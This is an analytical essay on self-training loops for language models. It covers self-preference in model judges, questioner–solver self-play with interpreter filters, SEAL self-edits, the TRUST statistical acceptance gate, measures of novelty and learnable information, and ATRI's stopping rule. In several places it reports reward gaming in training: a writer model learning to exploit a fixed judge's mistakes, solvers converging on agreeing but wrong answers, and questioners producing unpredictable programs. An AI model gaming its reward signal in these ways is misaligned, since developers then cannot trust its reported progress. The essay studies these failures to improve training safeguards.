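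### Do models favour their own text?

Song and colleagues say self-review is dangerous partly because of self-preference, a model's tendency to score text like its own higher regardless of quality. They cite *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) as evidence but do not test for self-preference in their own loop. They argue that as a model's style narrows, its preferences narrow too, so it accepts worse programs with greater confidence.

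This step needs more support than the finding that a model prefers its own text to other people's. That preference matters when a model compares the two, for instance when it reviews a mixture of human and machine-written code. In a self-training loop, every candidate comes from the same model. If the judge added the same bonus to each one, a top-quarter rule would select the same programs as before. A fixed threshold would let more through, but the bonus alone would not change how the candidates rank.

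Self-preference distorts the selection only if the judge rates the model's more typical outputs higher. The perplexity rule does this by definition. Whether a judge that labels outputs "good" or "bad" also does this is an open question. Researchers could test it by comparing the judge's errors on typical and atypical programs of equal quality.

A reviewer from another model family would remove the most direct link between writer and judge, but it would still be only a limited outside check. Although its parameters stay fixed while the writer trains, the writer can learn to exploit its mistakes, and two models trained on similar text probably make some of the same mistakes.

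### Checking the questions or checking the answers

In a questioner–solver loop, developers can use an outside check to decide which questions enter training or which answers earn a reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied these two uses separately in *Survive or Collapse*. The same model, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote a Python program and an input as the questioner and predicted the program's output as the solver.

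With the question filter on, an interpreter ran each program twice and admitted it only if both runs finished with the same output. With the filter off, every response in a readable format entered the pool. The solver was rewarded either for matching the interpreter's output or according to the share of its 16 answers that agreed. The questioner received a higher reward when the solver failed, judged against either the interpreter's output or the output the questioner had claimed.

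The researchers repeated the experiment in a tiny language with 15 operators, in which every valid expression gives exactly one integer. This language was not in the model's original training. Before the loop began, the model correctly answered about 14% of the Python questions and 53% of the questions in the small language.

| Questioner's reward | Solver's reward | Python, filter on | Python, filter off | Small language, filter on | Small language, filter off |
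|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | Interpreter | 71% | 0.2% | 61% | 50% |
| Interpreter | Agreement | 67% | 0.2% | 63% | 38% |
| Own claim | Agreement | 67% | 0.7% | 60% | 18% |
| Own claim | Interpreter | not run | 0.6% | not run | 58% |

On Python, the solver learned with the filter and collapsed without it, whichever reward was used. Without the filter, a solver rewarded for agreement soon gave answers that matched each other but were wrong. Within about 200 steps, the gap between its reward and its true accuracy was close to its maximum of one. The interpreter-based reward failed because the questioner produced programs whose output depended on details such as the order in which Python lists the members of a set. The solver cannot predict such output, so the reward provides no useful training signal.

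Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter is enough for stability and that no reward achieves it without the filter. The second conclusion holds only for Python. In the small language, solvers with an interpreter-based reward stayed near their starting accuracy without any filter, because no valid expression has an ambiguous output.

The first half is also too broad. Shafayat and colleagues used problems with known answers, which were presumably well posed, and their agreement reward still collapsed after 400 to 600 steps. Pu and colleagues trained for up to 700 steps with the filter on and saw no collapse. One possible reason is that the model's most common answer for the output of a short program is usually right. Shafayat and colleagues' training likewise stayed stable on the easiest third of their problems. Filtering the questions does not correct the model when it confidently gives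 the same wrong answer most of the time.

The stable runs did use outside information, because the filter rejected every program that failed to run or gave inconsistent results. The experiment shows that an outside check like this can help a great deal even when it never grades an answer.

On Python, training collapsed faster when the interpreter checked the questioner and the solver was rewarded for agreement than when neither role used the interpreter. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox, and suggest that clean, well-structured questions help the solver's answers converge. The results on the small language give this idea less support, since the same combination ended at 38%, compared with 18% when neither role used the interpreter.

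They then let each failed program through the filter with a fixed probability. At 5%, the gap between reward and accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on test questions of the same kind barely changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%. At 20%, test accuracy was still 65.1%, but at 40% it was 0.4%. A broader average over several kinds of task hid this collapse because it stayed slightly above its starting level. This is a reason to compare the reward with a true measure of accuracy during training, since ordinary test scores may not reveal the problem.

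The exact thresholds are less certain. In another run, Pu and colleagues used the strict filter for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. By step 500, accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% under the strict filter. The run that leaked at the same rate from the start did much better, which is hard to explain unless runs vary considerably. Pu and colleagues contrast their results with those of Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), who found that reinforcement learning on fixed problems tolerates up to 15% wrong verdicts with little loss. In self-play, a bad question can also influence which questions come next.

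Even with strict checking, progress stopped late in training, when fewer than 1% of the questioner's outputs entered the pool. Letting some invalid programs through did not help. Pu and colleagues recommend occasionally adding new tasks from outside instead.

### Accepting a whole update

A rule that accepted or rejected whole updates would have stopped most of Song and colleagues' loops immediately. On SantaCoder, StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5-Coder, a comparison of HumanEval+ scores before and after training would have rejected the first round under every selection rule.

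Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, use such a comparison to teach a model to write better update text. Their method, SEAL, gives the model a passage and asks it to write "self-edits", usually lists of implications of the passage. The procedure then has two loops:

1. In the inner loop, a program fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on one self-edit. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
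2. In the outer loop, the program compares the scores of the copies and trains the original model to write self-edits like the one that gave the greatest improvement.

The copies serve only to measure the self-edits and do not replace the original model, which instead learns to write better self-edits. The acceptance rule applies to each self-edit, but a self-edit's value depends on the complete update and on the current model, because a text that is useful for training one version may be redundant for the next. Zweiger and colleagues therefore generate and score new self-edits in each round.

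The researchers tested SEAL with Qwen2.5-7B on passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The model answered 32.7% of questions correctly without any training on the passage, and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Adding implications that the model wrote before any outer-loop training raised accuracy to 39.7%. After two outer-loop rounds, each with 50 passages and five self-edits per passage, accuracy reached 47.0%. Implications written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, gave 46.3%. When the researchers trained one model on 200 passages together, SEAL's self-edits gave 43.8% and GPT-4.1's gave 39.4%.

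A second test used visual puzzles from ARC, a benchmark of abstract reasoning. Each self-edit specified how to vary the puzzle's examples and which training settings to use, such as the learning rate. The share of self-edits that led to a correct solution rose from 20% to 72.5%. The test was small, with eight evaluation puzzles and five self-edits for each, and the researchers had selected puzzles that the model could solve with a suitable training configuration.

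The rule is an outside check because it relies on questions with known answers. Ordinary text doesn't come with such questions, so the rule is hard to use there. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while it still has the passage in view. This would save labour, but it would turn the rule into a self-gate. If the model misread the passage, the error could affect both the self-edit and the questions meant to test it. Even with good questions, a false implication can pass if no question depends on it.

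Slow scoring is another obstacle. Each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds to score, so scoring the 500 in the SQuAD experiment one after another would take roughly four to six hours. By comparison, checking a final mathematical answer can require only matching two strings.

The score also covers only the passage in question. When Zweiger and colleagues applied a series of self-edits to the same model, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined. An update can therefore score well on its own passage and still make the model worse overall. A broader test would catch more of this damage, but repeated testing creates a statistical problem.

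### Testing one update after another

Suppose a developer tests each proposed update so strictly that a harmful one has only a 5% chance of passing. If 30 harmful updates are tested and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The usual practice, a *greedy gate*, is less strict. It accepts any update that scores higher than the current version on a validation set, which an update with no real effect does nearly half the time. Reusing the same validation questions increases the risk, because later proposals can draw on earlier results and fit the peculiarities of those questions.

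*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes a stricter procedure called TRUST. The paper applies it to AI agents that revise their own prompts, memory and workflow while the underlying language model stays fixed. As in retraining, the decision is whether to keep the old version or replace it.

TRUST limits the *false evolution rate*, the expected share of accepted updates that reduce true performance by at least a tolerance ε. This guarantee is weaker than avoiding every false acceptance, which would require much stronger evidence for each update. In the experiments, ε was 10 percentage points and the limit on the rate was 30%.

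The test works like a series of bets on the new version, starting with a capital of one. For each validation task, D is the new version's score minus the old one's, and Y = (1 + D)/2 puts this difference on a scale from zero to one. An update that is exactly 10 points worse has an average Y of 0.45. If the bet stakes a fraction η of the capital, the result multiplies the capital by

1 + η · (Y − 0.45) / 0.45.

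With η = 0.4, a task multiplies the capital by 1.49 if only the new version solves it, by 0.60 if only the old version does, and by 1.04 if they tie. If the update is at least 10 points worse, the capital cannot grow on average, so its chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. TRUST accepts the update as soon as the capital reaches 1/α, and keeps the old version if the validation tasks run out first. An update that wins on 30% of tasks, loses on 10% and ties on the rest would bring the capital to 100 after about 50 tasks.

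To choose α, the basic form of TRUST first divides the 30% limit equally over 30 rounds, giving each round a budget of 1%. It then sets α to 0.01 times one more than the number of updates accepted so far. The first update requires a capital of 100, and once it is accepted, the next requires 50.

This relaxation is safe because each false acceptance is a smaller share of the total when there are more acceptances. If the procedure has already accepted three updates, another one makes up at most a quarter of the final total. Its chance of being a false acceptance is at most 4%, so it adds at most 1% to the expected false share. Over 30 rounds, these additions total at most 30%.

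TRUST adjusts this scheme in two ways. For tasks that may have appeared in earlier rounds, it raises the break-even value slightly above 0.45 to offset the advantage of reuse. It also lets a language model give promising updates a larger share of the remaining budget. Bad advice can waste the budget but cannot make TRUST exceed it, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the model's judgment. This is an attractive way to use an unreliable judge, but the measured benefit was small. The final score was 44.9% with the advice and 43.8% without it, and each figure had a standard error of more than one point.

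Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with the greedy gate and three other statistical gates on question answering and programming. They tested six combinations of three benchmarks and two models, with five runs of 30 rounds for each. The table gives averages over the six combinations for four of the gates. For this comparison, they counted every accepted update that failed to improve performance as a false acceptance, which is a stricter definition than the guarantee uses. The largest drop is the greatest fall from an earlier level during a run.

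| Gate | False share of accepted updates | Share of improving updates accepted | Final gain, in points | Largest drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.6% | 51% | 23.6 | 4.96 |
| PACE (tests each round separately) | 1.1% | 8% | 22.4 | 0.01 |
| SGM-H (limits the chance of any false acceptance) | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 | 0 |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14% | 24.8 | 0.05 |

TRUST greatly reduced false acceptances, but it gained only 1.2 points more than the greedy gate on average, and the greedy gate finished ahead in two of the six combinations. The greedy gate accepted many bad updates but also far more good ones, so it improved quickly at first and then lost some of that gain. SGM-H accepted too few updates, only three across all its runs, so it had almost no chance to help or harm the model.

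Several small losses could also add up without violating the guarantee, because an update that loses nine points doesn't count as a false acceptance when the tolerance is ten. The correction for reused tasks depends on a strength that Gao and colleagues assume rather than estimate from data. In one set of runs without that correction, 23% of accepted updates failed to improve performance.

In a loop that retrains a model, the biggest drawback would be the rejected improvements. TRUST rejected about six of every seven good updates. That is tolerable when an update is a new prompt, but much less so when each one requires a training run.

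## What it means for self-generated text to be new

The acceptance rules described so far try to separate good outputs from bad ones. A loop can also waste training on outputs that are good but familiar. A model that always gets 2 + 2 right, for example, learns nothing from another correct answer. Some developers therefore select or weight outputs by novelty, meaning how far a text departs from a stated reference. Whether a text counts as new can depend on the reference chosen. Astronomers discovered the rings of Uranus in 1977, so "Uranus has rings" would be new to a model trained only on text from before then, but not to any current language model.

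### New compared with what

The simplest test of whether a text is new is to compare its wording with earlier examples. Self-Instruct does this by keeping an instruction only if its ROUGE-L score against every earlier one is below 0.7. A common form of ROUGE-L is 2m/(a + b), where a and b are the lengths of the two texts in words and m is the number of words they share in the same order. "Prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even" and "Prove that the sum of two odd squares is even" share nine of their ten words and score 0.9, so the filter drops one of them although the problems differ. "What is the capital of France" and "Which city is the seat of the French government" score only 0.4, so it keeps both although they ask the same thing. Passing the filter is also weak evidence of quality. Yizhong Wang and colleagues reviewed 200 of the instructions that Self-Instruct had generated, each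 with one worked example. They judged that 92% described a valid task but only 58% of the outputs were correct.

Other rules compare meanings. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a trained encoder computes for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, define the novelty of an output y as its distance from the closest document d in the training corpus C:

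novelty(y) = min over d in C of (1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d)))

Here φ is the encoder, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. This measure can detect a long paraphrase that shares no phrases with the original. The raw scores are hard to interpret because they also depend on a text's length and subject, so Davydov and colleagues divide each similarity by the median for human-written text that wasn't in the corpus. When SmolLM, a small open model, continued a human document, the result was about one, meaning its text was roughly as close to the training corpus as new human writing. When it had no document to continue, its text was closer to the corpus.

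Surprisal under the current model measures how new a text is relative to everything the model has learned, so the reference changes whenever the model trains. It is usually averaged over tokens and depends on wording as well as content, so a familiar fact in an odd style can score highly. Wang and colleagues use a narrower reference, the small *proxy model* they fit to the previous round. A fact that the main model has known since its original training can still count as new if the previous round contained nothing like it.

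Another option is to train a detector to recognize new problems. *OCNR* (Lee, Nam and colleagues, 2026) uses a *one-class* detector, which learns only from problems the solver has already used and treats anything outside the region they occupy as new. The detector works on the solver's internal representations, so two problems count as similar if this solver encodes them similarly. The method penalizes the questioner for problems inside that region. According to the paper's summary, this lets self-play keep improving for many more rounds on mathematics and coding benchmarks.

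### Variety, difficulty and originality

A batch of ten questions on ten subjects is varied, but none of the questions is new if the model trained on the same ten in the previous round. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *diversity illusion* for training data that looks varied while the underlying problems keep recurring. The paper examines R-Zero, which groups similarly worded questions within each batch and penalises each question by its group's share of the batch, so a question in a group of 12 in a batch of 120 gets a penalty of 0.1. As training went on, this penalty fell, but there was more repetition of both questions from earlier rounds and the same kind of reasoning within a round.

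They distinguish two forms of the illusion. In the *local* form, questions differ within a batch but repeat those of earlier batches, which the penalty doesn't take into account. In the *surface* form, questions tell different stories but are solved the same way. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits can lead to the same equations as one about cars and wheels.

Their remedy changes both the reference and the measure. A coding model translates each question into a short Python program with generic variable names, and an encoder computes an embedding of the program. The training procedure compares this embedding with a memory of valid questions from all earlier rounds and applies the penalty

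P = ½ · [highest similarity − 0.5]₊ + ½ · [average similarity − 0.25]₊

where [z]₊ equals z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The first term penalises a near-copy of one earlier question, and the second penalises questions from a crowded area. A highest similarity of 0.8 and an average of 0.35 give a penalty of 0.2, which is large compared with the maximum difficulty reward of 0.5.

On seven mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 42.6% before training, 49.1% after R-Zero, 50.7% after three rounds of R-Diverse, and 52.6% after five. R-Zero usually levels off or declines after three rounds. R-Diverse also fills 30% of the solver's training set with earlier problems to prevent forgetting, so its gains may not come entirely from the better measure of novelty.

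Novelty also differs from difficulty. A model may keep failing to multiply twelve-digit numbers after seeing thousands of examples, and it may answer an easy question about an unfamiliar subject at once. R-Zero's main reward, based on agreement among the solver's answers, measures difficulty and doesn't depend on whether the solver has seen similar questions before. (An ambiguous question can split the answers just as well.)

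Text is original in the world if it is new compared with everything people have written or discovered, the largest possible reference. No measure in use can check this. The training corpus is the closest substitute, but it omits private and unpublished work and anything written after the corpus was collected. Original wording is also easy to produce, because most long sentences that a model writes have probably never appeared before.

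### Learnable information

Random text causes the most trouble for measures based on surprisal. A string of random characters has higher surprisal than almost any discovery, yet training on it cannot help a model predict the next random string. *Learnable information* is the part of a text's unpredictability that training can turn into better predictions.

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, illustrates the idea with an artificial agent that has a camera. In a dark room, everything the agent sees is predictable. In front of a screen of white noise, nothing is. Both are boring, on his account, because the agent's predictions cannot improve in either place. He defines how interesting data are as the rate at which a learner's shortest description of them shrinks. For one training step, this is the number of bits saved:

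progress(x) = s_before(x) − s_after(x)

where s is the surprisal of x before and after the step. His own work shows the change in thinking: a system from 1990 earned its reward for prediction error, and one from 1991 earned it for improved prediction.

A naive use of the formula counts memorising a random string as progress, because memorising the string lowers its surprisal. Measuring the improvement on other text avoids this problem, as does subtracting the bits needed to store what the model memorised.

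Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, measure the improvement on other data. They want to choose the labelled example whose use in training would most reduce the model's loss on a *holdout set*, examples kept out of training. (Loss here is the surprisal of the correct label.) Training on every candidate separately would take too long, so they derive a shortcut:

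1. Bayes' rule turns the effect of a candidate on the holdout labels into the effect of the holdout labels on the candidate.
2. The score then becomes the candidate's loss under the current model minus its loss under a model that has also learned from the holdout set.
3. A small model trained only on the holdout set replaces the second model, which would otherwise need retraining after every step.

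This gives

score(x, y) = L(y|x; current model) − L(y|x; holdout model).

An example the current model has already learned has a low loss under both models. An example that is randomly mislabelled, or unlike anything in the holdout set, has a high loss under both. The score is high only when the holdout model predicts the label well and the current model doesn't.

The experiments show that surprisal alone can fail badly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, training on the examples with the highest loss gave a final accuracy of 90%, compared with 87% for random selection. After the researchers gave 10% of the images random labels, choosing the highest-loss examples gave 28%, compared with 85% for random selection and 91% for the researchers' score.

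Those tests covered image recognition and two small text-classification tasks. *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023) adapts the score to ordinary language-model training. *No Train No Gain* (2023) lists the extra computation the method requires: training the holdout model, scoring the whole training set with it, and running the current model on many candidates to choose each batch.

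In a self-training loop, using reliable human text as the holdout ties the score to the outside world. If the model wrote the holdout text, its misconceptions will be easy to predict from that text, so the score will no longer count them as noise.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, offer a more general definition. They look for the program P that describes a dataset X most briefly while running within a time limit T:

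P* = the program that minimises |P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

|P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average surprisal that remains when the program predicts the data. The length of the best program is the *epiplexity* of the data, and the remaining surprisal is its *time-bounded entropy*. For random strings, the best program is a very short one that gives every string the same probability, so the epiplexity is close to zero and the entropy is high. Repetitive text scores low on both. High epiplexity requires patterns that take a long program to describe.

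Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. For a rough estimate, they take the model's loss on each training example just before it trains on that example, subtract the final model's loss on the same example, and add up the differences. This sum is the area between the loss curve and its final level. Among web text, chess games and small images, the text had the highest epiplexity and the images had the lowest. Over 99% of the information in the images was random.

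The definition applies to large datasets and gives no score for a single sentence. High epiplexity also doesn't mean that a dataset's patterns are useful for a particular task. More importantly for self-training, the basic definition doesn't account for what a model already knows, so an encyclopedia the model has learned thoroughly still scores highly. Finzi and colleagues mention a version conditioned on an existing model, which is what a self-training loop would need, but they don't develop it.

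*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reports the epiplexity of questioner–solver data over nine rounds. Rewards for both roles gradually rose while epiplexity remained unstable. On one type of task, the questioner's reward rose from −0.78 to −0.48 between the first two rounds, while epiplexity rose only from 75,700 to 76,700 bits. So a rising reward is weak evidence that a loop is still producing anything the model can learn from.

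### Five texts compared

Suppose a model has trained only on text from before 1977, and each reference includes the sentence "Saturn has rings". The table gives the verdicts expected from the definitions, not experimental results. For epiplexity, each column represents a large collection of similar texts, and the measure accounts for what the model has already learned.

| Measure | Known fact: "Saturn has rings" | Paraphrase: "Bands of ice and rock circle the sixth planet" | Random string: "q7 zx0 vk3 pl9" | Fabrication: "Venus has rings" | Discovery: "Uranus has rings" |
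|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap below 0.7 | Old | New | New | New | New |
| Distance in meaning | Old | Old | New | Borderline | Borderline |
| Surprisal, current model | Old | Partly new | Very new | New | New |
| Surprisal, proxy model | Old | New | Very new | New | New |
| Detector of seen examples | Old | Probably old | New | Borderline | Borderline |
| Compression progress | None | Little | None, unless memorised | Some | Some |
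| Holdout score | Low | Low | Low | Low, unless the holdout text repeats the error | Low, unless the holdout text supports it |
| Epiplexity, given the model | Low | Low | Low | High if the falsehoods follow a pattern | High if the facts follow a pattern |

The paraphrase counts as new by word overlap and, to some extent, by both surprisal measures. The random string passes the first five tests. Because nonsense can so easily count as novel, Davydov and colleagues restricted part of their analysis to correct answers. Measures of learnable information are much better at ruling out the random string.

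None of the measures can separate the fabrication from the discovery using the two sentences alone, because they have the same form and differ by one name. The model can learn either sentence and would then predict it better when it came up again. Only the holdout score could tell them apart, and only if the holdout text contained evidence about Uranus, such as later observations. Without that evidence, the discovery would score as noise.

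The table also depends on its assumption about the references. If the previous round consisted entirely of recipes, the proxy model would rate all five texts as new, including the known fact.

### Whether a model's own output can be new to it

Text that a model samples from its own probabilities contains, on average, nothing the model failed to predict. Individual samples can still have high surprisal, and a developer might select those in the hope of finding new material.

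Suppose a model, asked for the year of a treaty, answers 1912 with a probability of 70%, 1913 with 20%, 1921 with 8% and 1905 with 2%. The surprisals are about 0.5, 2.3, 3.6 and 5.6 bits. A rule that accepts only answers above three bits keeps 1921 and 1905. If the next model imitates the accepted answers exactly, it gives 1921 in 80% of cases and 1905 in 20%. Training has added no information about the treaty and has moved the model to the answers it rated least likely. If 1912 was right, accuracy falls from 70% to zero. Weighting answers by their surprisal is milder but still reduces the share of 1912 to 29%. Selecting high-surprisal samples helps only when the unlikely answers tend to be right, which can't be determined from surprisal.

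A model's output can be new to it in another sense, because the surprisal of a text depends on what comes before it. A model asked for the factors of 8,633 might give 89 and 97 a probability of 1% if it has to answer immediately, but 99% after a page of trial division. Training it to give the answer straight after the question lets it answer without the trial division.

The main argument of gwern's essay *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* is that training on a model's output can store the results of computation, even when it adds no outside information. In chess, one of gwern's examples, the rules already determine which moves are good, but finding them takes a lot of searching. A language model trained on games by Stockfish, a powerful chess program, can play fairly well without any search. Lee and Liang's model likewise learned to produce in one attempt what their filter would have selected.

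The usual objection is the *data processing inequality*. If a text Y depends on the world W only through existing data X, then Y cannot contain more information about W than X does:

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

I stands for mutual information, the amount you learn about one thing from knowing another. gwern replies that the inequality ignores limits on computation, since no real model extracts everything its data imply. Finzi and colleagues make the same point formally. An observer with unlimited computing time learns nothing new from being told the factors of 8,633, because they can be computed from the number itself, but an observer with limited time can.

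Computation doesn't always produce something learnable, though. Finzi and colleagues tested this with cellular automata, in which a simple rule repeatedly updates a row of cells that are either on or off. They trained language models to predict the state of 64 cells after 48 updates, using three rules that were equally simple and took the same amount of computation to run. The first rule's outputs were easy to learn and had little epiplexity. The second rule's outputs looked random, and training made no progress. On the third rule's outputs, predictions improved slowly and epiplexity was high.

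The inequality also still limits what a model can learn from its own output about facts that its data don't imply, such as the gender of the French noun in gwern's earlier example. A model's output can therefore be new to it as the result of a calculation, but not as evidence about the world.

Search, tools and documents can loosen these limits. Search tries many candidates and keeps the best, which works well when there is a reliable way to rank them, as the rules provide in chess. For the treaty, a search would return the year its scorer ranked highest. A tool such as a Python interpreter performs calculations the model would often get wrong, and a tool that queries a database or a measuring instrument can also supply facts. People can add information by choosing among outputs, but each choice adds little. Picking one of 1,024 samples adds at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. gwern considers corrections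 of mistakes especially valuable.

Source documents bring in facts directly. If a model writes an article using someone's private files, later models can learn facts from it that they might have no other way to learn. A model can also combine documents with its own computation. In Zweiger and colleagues' SEAL experiment, the model learned more from a passage by adding its own list of implications. Valid implications add no facts beyond those that the passage and the model's existing knowledge support, but they spell out what the model would otherwise have to work out.

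Mixing documents with a model's own text creates a problem for rules based on surprisal. G. and Lindsey (2026) found in *From Simulation to Enaction* that chat models are less uncertain when they read their own writing. Five models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers. The entropy of every model's next-token predictions was lowest on its own answers. The gap was essentially absent in models of about two billion parameters but reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion (a nat is roughly 1.44 bits). Llama-3.1-70B showed no gap before it was trained as a chat assistant. G. and Lindsey note that the models they tested are well behind frontier models.

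Their measure is uncertainty about the next token, not the surprisal of the text already read, but the two are related because an unexpected word tends to make the model less certain about what follows. A rule that rewards surprisal under the current model may therefore favour outside documents over the model's own text even when both contain the same facts. Low uncertainty isn't evidence that a text is true, because a model can also have low uncertainty when it reads its own mistakes.

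## Novelty measured against the previous round

A questioner–solver loop can keep producing problems and updates long after the problems have stopped being useful. ATRI (Adaptive Training Regulation via Information-gain), which Wang and colleagues add to R-Zero, is meant to detect this from the text alone. It uses surprisal under the proxy model to weight samples and to decide when to stop the loop.

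### The algorithm

Each round of ATRI has six steps:

1. A program takes a fresh copy of Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters, and trains it once through the previous round's questions and answers. This copy is the proxy model M.
2. The questioner writes new questions. The proxy gives each one a cost, which is its surprisal per token.
3. The program subtracts the average cost of the previous round's questions from the cost of each new question. The difference, c, is the question's *gain*.
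4. ATRI multiplies each question's *advantage*, its reward relative to the batch average, by c, or by zero if c is negative, and then updates the questioner.
5. The solver answers questions from the updated questioner. ATRI weights the answers in the same way, using the cost of each answer given its question.
6. The program subtracts the previous round's average cost per question–answer pair from the new round's average, which gives the gain of the whole round, C. The loop stops when C has stayed below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row.

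Suppose the previous round's answers had an average surprisal of 1.0 nats per token. A new answer with a surprisal of 1.3 gets a weight of 0.3, while one at 0.9 gets a weight of zero and has no effect on training. The weight multiplies an advantage that can be negative, so novelty alone isn't rewarded. Training makes a novel answer more likely if it matches the majority and less likely if it doesn't. If the unusual solutions to a problem mostly end in minority answers, the weighting steers the solver away from unusual solutions.

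ATRI's score falls between a self-gate and an outside check. The proxy is separate from the model in training, but it learns from text that the loop produced and changes every round. Any information about which answers are right has to come from the majority vote.

### What the gain measures

Wang and colleagues call C the "learnable information gain", although surprisal under the proxy also includes unlearnable noise. (*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* uses the same phrase but measures epiplexity.)

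To see what C does measure, write p₀ for the distribution of the previous round's text and p₁ for that of the new round. The surprisal of a text under the proxy splits into two parts:

−log M(x) = −log p₁(x) + log(p₁(x)/M(x))

Over text drawn from p₁, the first part averages H(p₁), the entropy of the new round, and the second averages KL(p₁‖M). The new round therefore costs H(p₁) + KL(p₁‖M) on average. By the same reasoning, the previous round costs H(p₀) + KL(p₀‖M). Subtracting one from the other gives

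C = [KL(p₁‖M) − KL(p₀‖M)] + [H(p₁) − H(p₀)].

If the proxy fits the previous round exactly, M equals p₀ and KL(p₀‖M) is zero, which leaves

C = KL(p₁‖p₀) + [H(p₁) − H(p₀)].

The divergence measures how far the text has moved since the previous round, and the difference in entropy measures how much more varied it has become. (Wang and colleagues average all of these quantities per token, which the formulas above leave out.)

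Suppose the previous round was 90% algebra problems and 10% geometry problems, and ignore any differences within each kind. An exact proxy has a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats on algebra and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 nats on geometry, so its average loss on that round is 0.325. If the next round is 60% algebra and 40% geometry, the average loss is 0.984 and the gain is about 0.66. The table gives this case and three others, in nats.

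| Previous round (algebra/geometry) | Next round | Divergence | Change in entropy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 60/40 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| 90/10 | 99/1 | 0.07 | −0.27 | −0.20 |
| 50/50 | 100/0 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 90/10 | 10/90 | 1.76 | 0 | 1.76 |

With only two kinds of text, the gain is the change in geometry's share multiplied by the difference in surprisal between the two kinds. After a 90/10 round that difference is 2.197 nats, so a rise of 30 percentage points gives a gain of 0.66 and a fall of nine points gives −0.20. After a 50/50 round, both kinds have a surprisal of 0.69 nats, so the gain is zero however the mix changes, even if geometry disappears completely.

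So a gain of zero can come from a round that is identical to the previous one or from a round that has lost some of its content. The loop would stop in either case, because zero is below the threshold and a second such round ends the loop. But the developer couldn't tell from the gain whether the loop had settled down harmlessly or lost half its content, and by the time it stopped, the model would already have trained on any narrower text.

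Reporting the two terms separately would remove this blind spot and should take little extra computation. The average loss on the new round, under a proxy fitted to that round, estimates H(p₁), and ATRI already trains that proxy at the start of the next round. Wang and colleagues note that shrinking variety can push the gain below zero, but their rule uses only the total.

The last row of the table shows a different weakness. ATRI has no record of anything before the previous round, so a loop that alternated between 90/10 and 10/90 would have a gain of 1.76 in every round, even though it would produce nothing new after the second.

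Real proxies don't fit exactly. Much of the error cancels in the subtraction, and Wang and colleagues show that it cancels completely when the two distributions are the same. But their proof treats the proxy as fixed. In practice, the proxy has trained on the previous round's texts but not the new ones, so it will probably predict the old texts slightly better even if both sets came from the same distribution. Training the proxy for only one pass over the data limits this bias, and computing the baseline on texts held back from the proxy's training would remove it.

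### The gain as a warning

Wang and colleagues ran a plain version of the loop for 15 rounds, with Qwen3-4B-Base and the competition problems in MATH. The gain reached zero at round 3. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at round 4 and then fell by about a third. They also tracked the variance of the rewards, the entropy of the model's predictions and two measures of variety in wording, but all four fluctuated with no clear sign of the coming drop.

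They sampled eight solutions to each of 500 held-out problems at several points in the run.

| Round | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Pass@8 fell by 19.8 points between the peak and the last round, so even with eight attempts the model could no longer solve many of the problems it had solved before. The number of distinct correct solutions fell by 47%. Lower accuracy explains part of that fall, since the average number of correct solutions among the eight fell by a third, from 3.4 to 2.3. The rest suggests that the remaining correct solutions had become more alike.

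The warning was less exceptional than Wang and colleagues suggest. Accuracy was already 4.7 points below its peak at round 8, though they write that the decline began at round 9, six rounds after the gain reached zero. The number of distinct correct solutions had started to fall by round 4, while accuracy was still rising. Measuring variety directly might therefore have provided a warning almost as early, although that first dip is small.

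It is also hard to tell how much the loop improved the model before its score declined. The peak of 43.0% is far below the 68.0% the untrained model scores on MATH-500 in the paper's main comparison, so the two tests must differ in their problems or grading.

Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to a form of sharpening. They sample at a temperature of 0.7 and discard the least likely tokens, so each round trains the model on a slightly narrower version of its own output, and correct but unlikely solutions gradually lose probability. This explains how a loop can deteriorate while each round looks much like the last. Their argument applies most directly to supervised fine-tuning, but their main experiments use reinforcement learning. They also prove that the gain falls over time, but the proof assumes that successive rounds differ less and less, which is close to assuming the result. They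 describe the rise, plateau and decline as an empirical regularity rather than a theorem.

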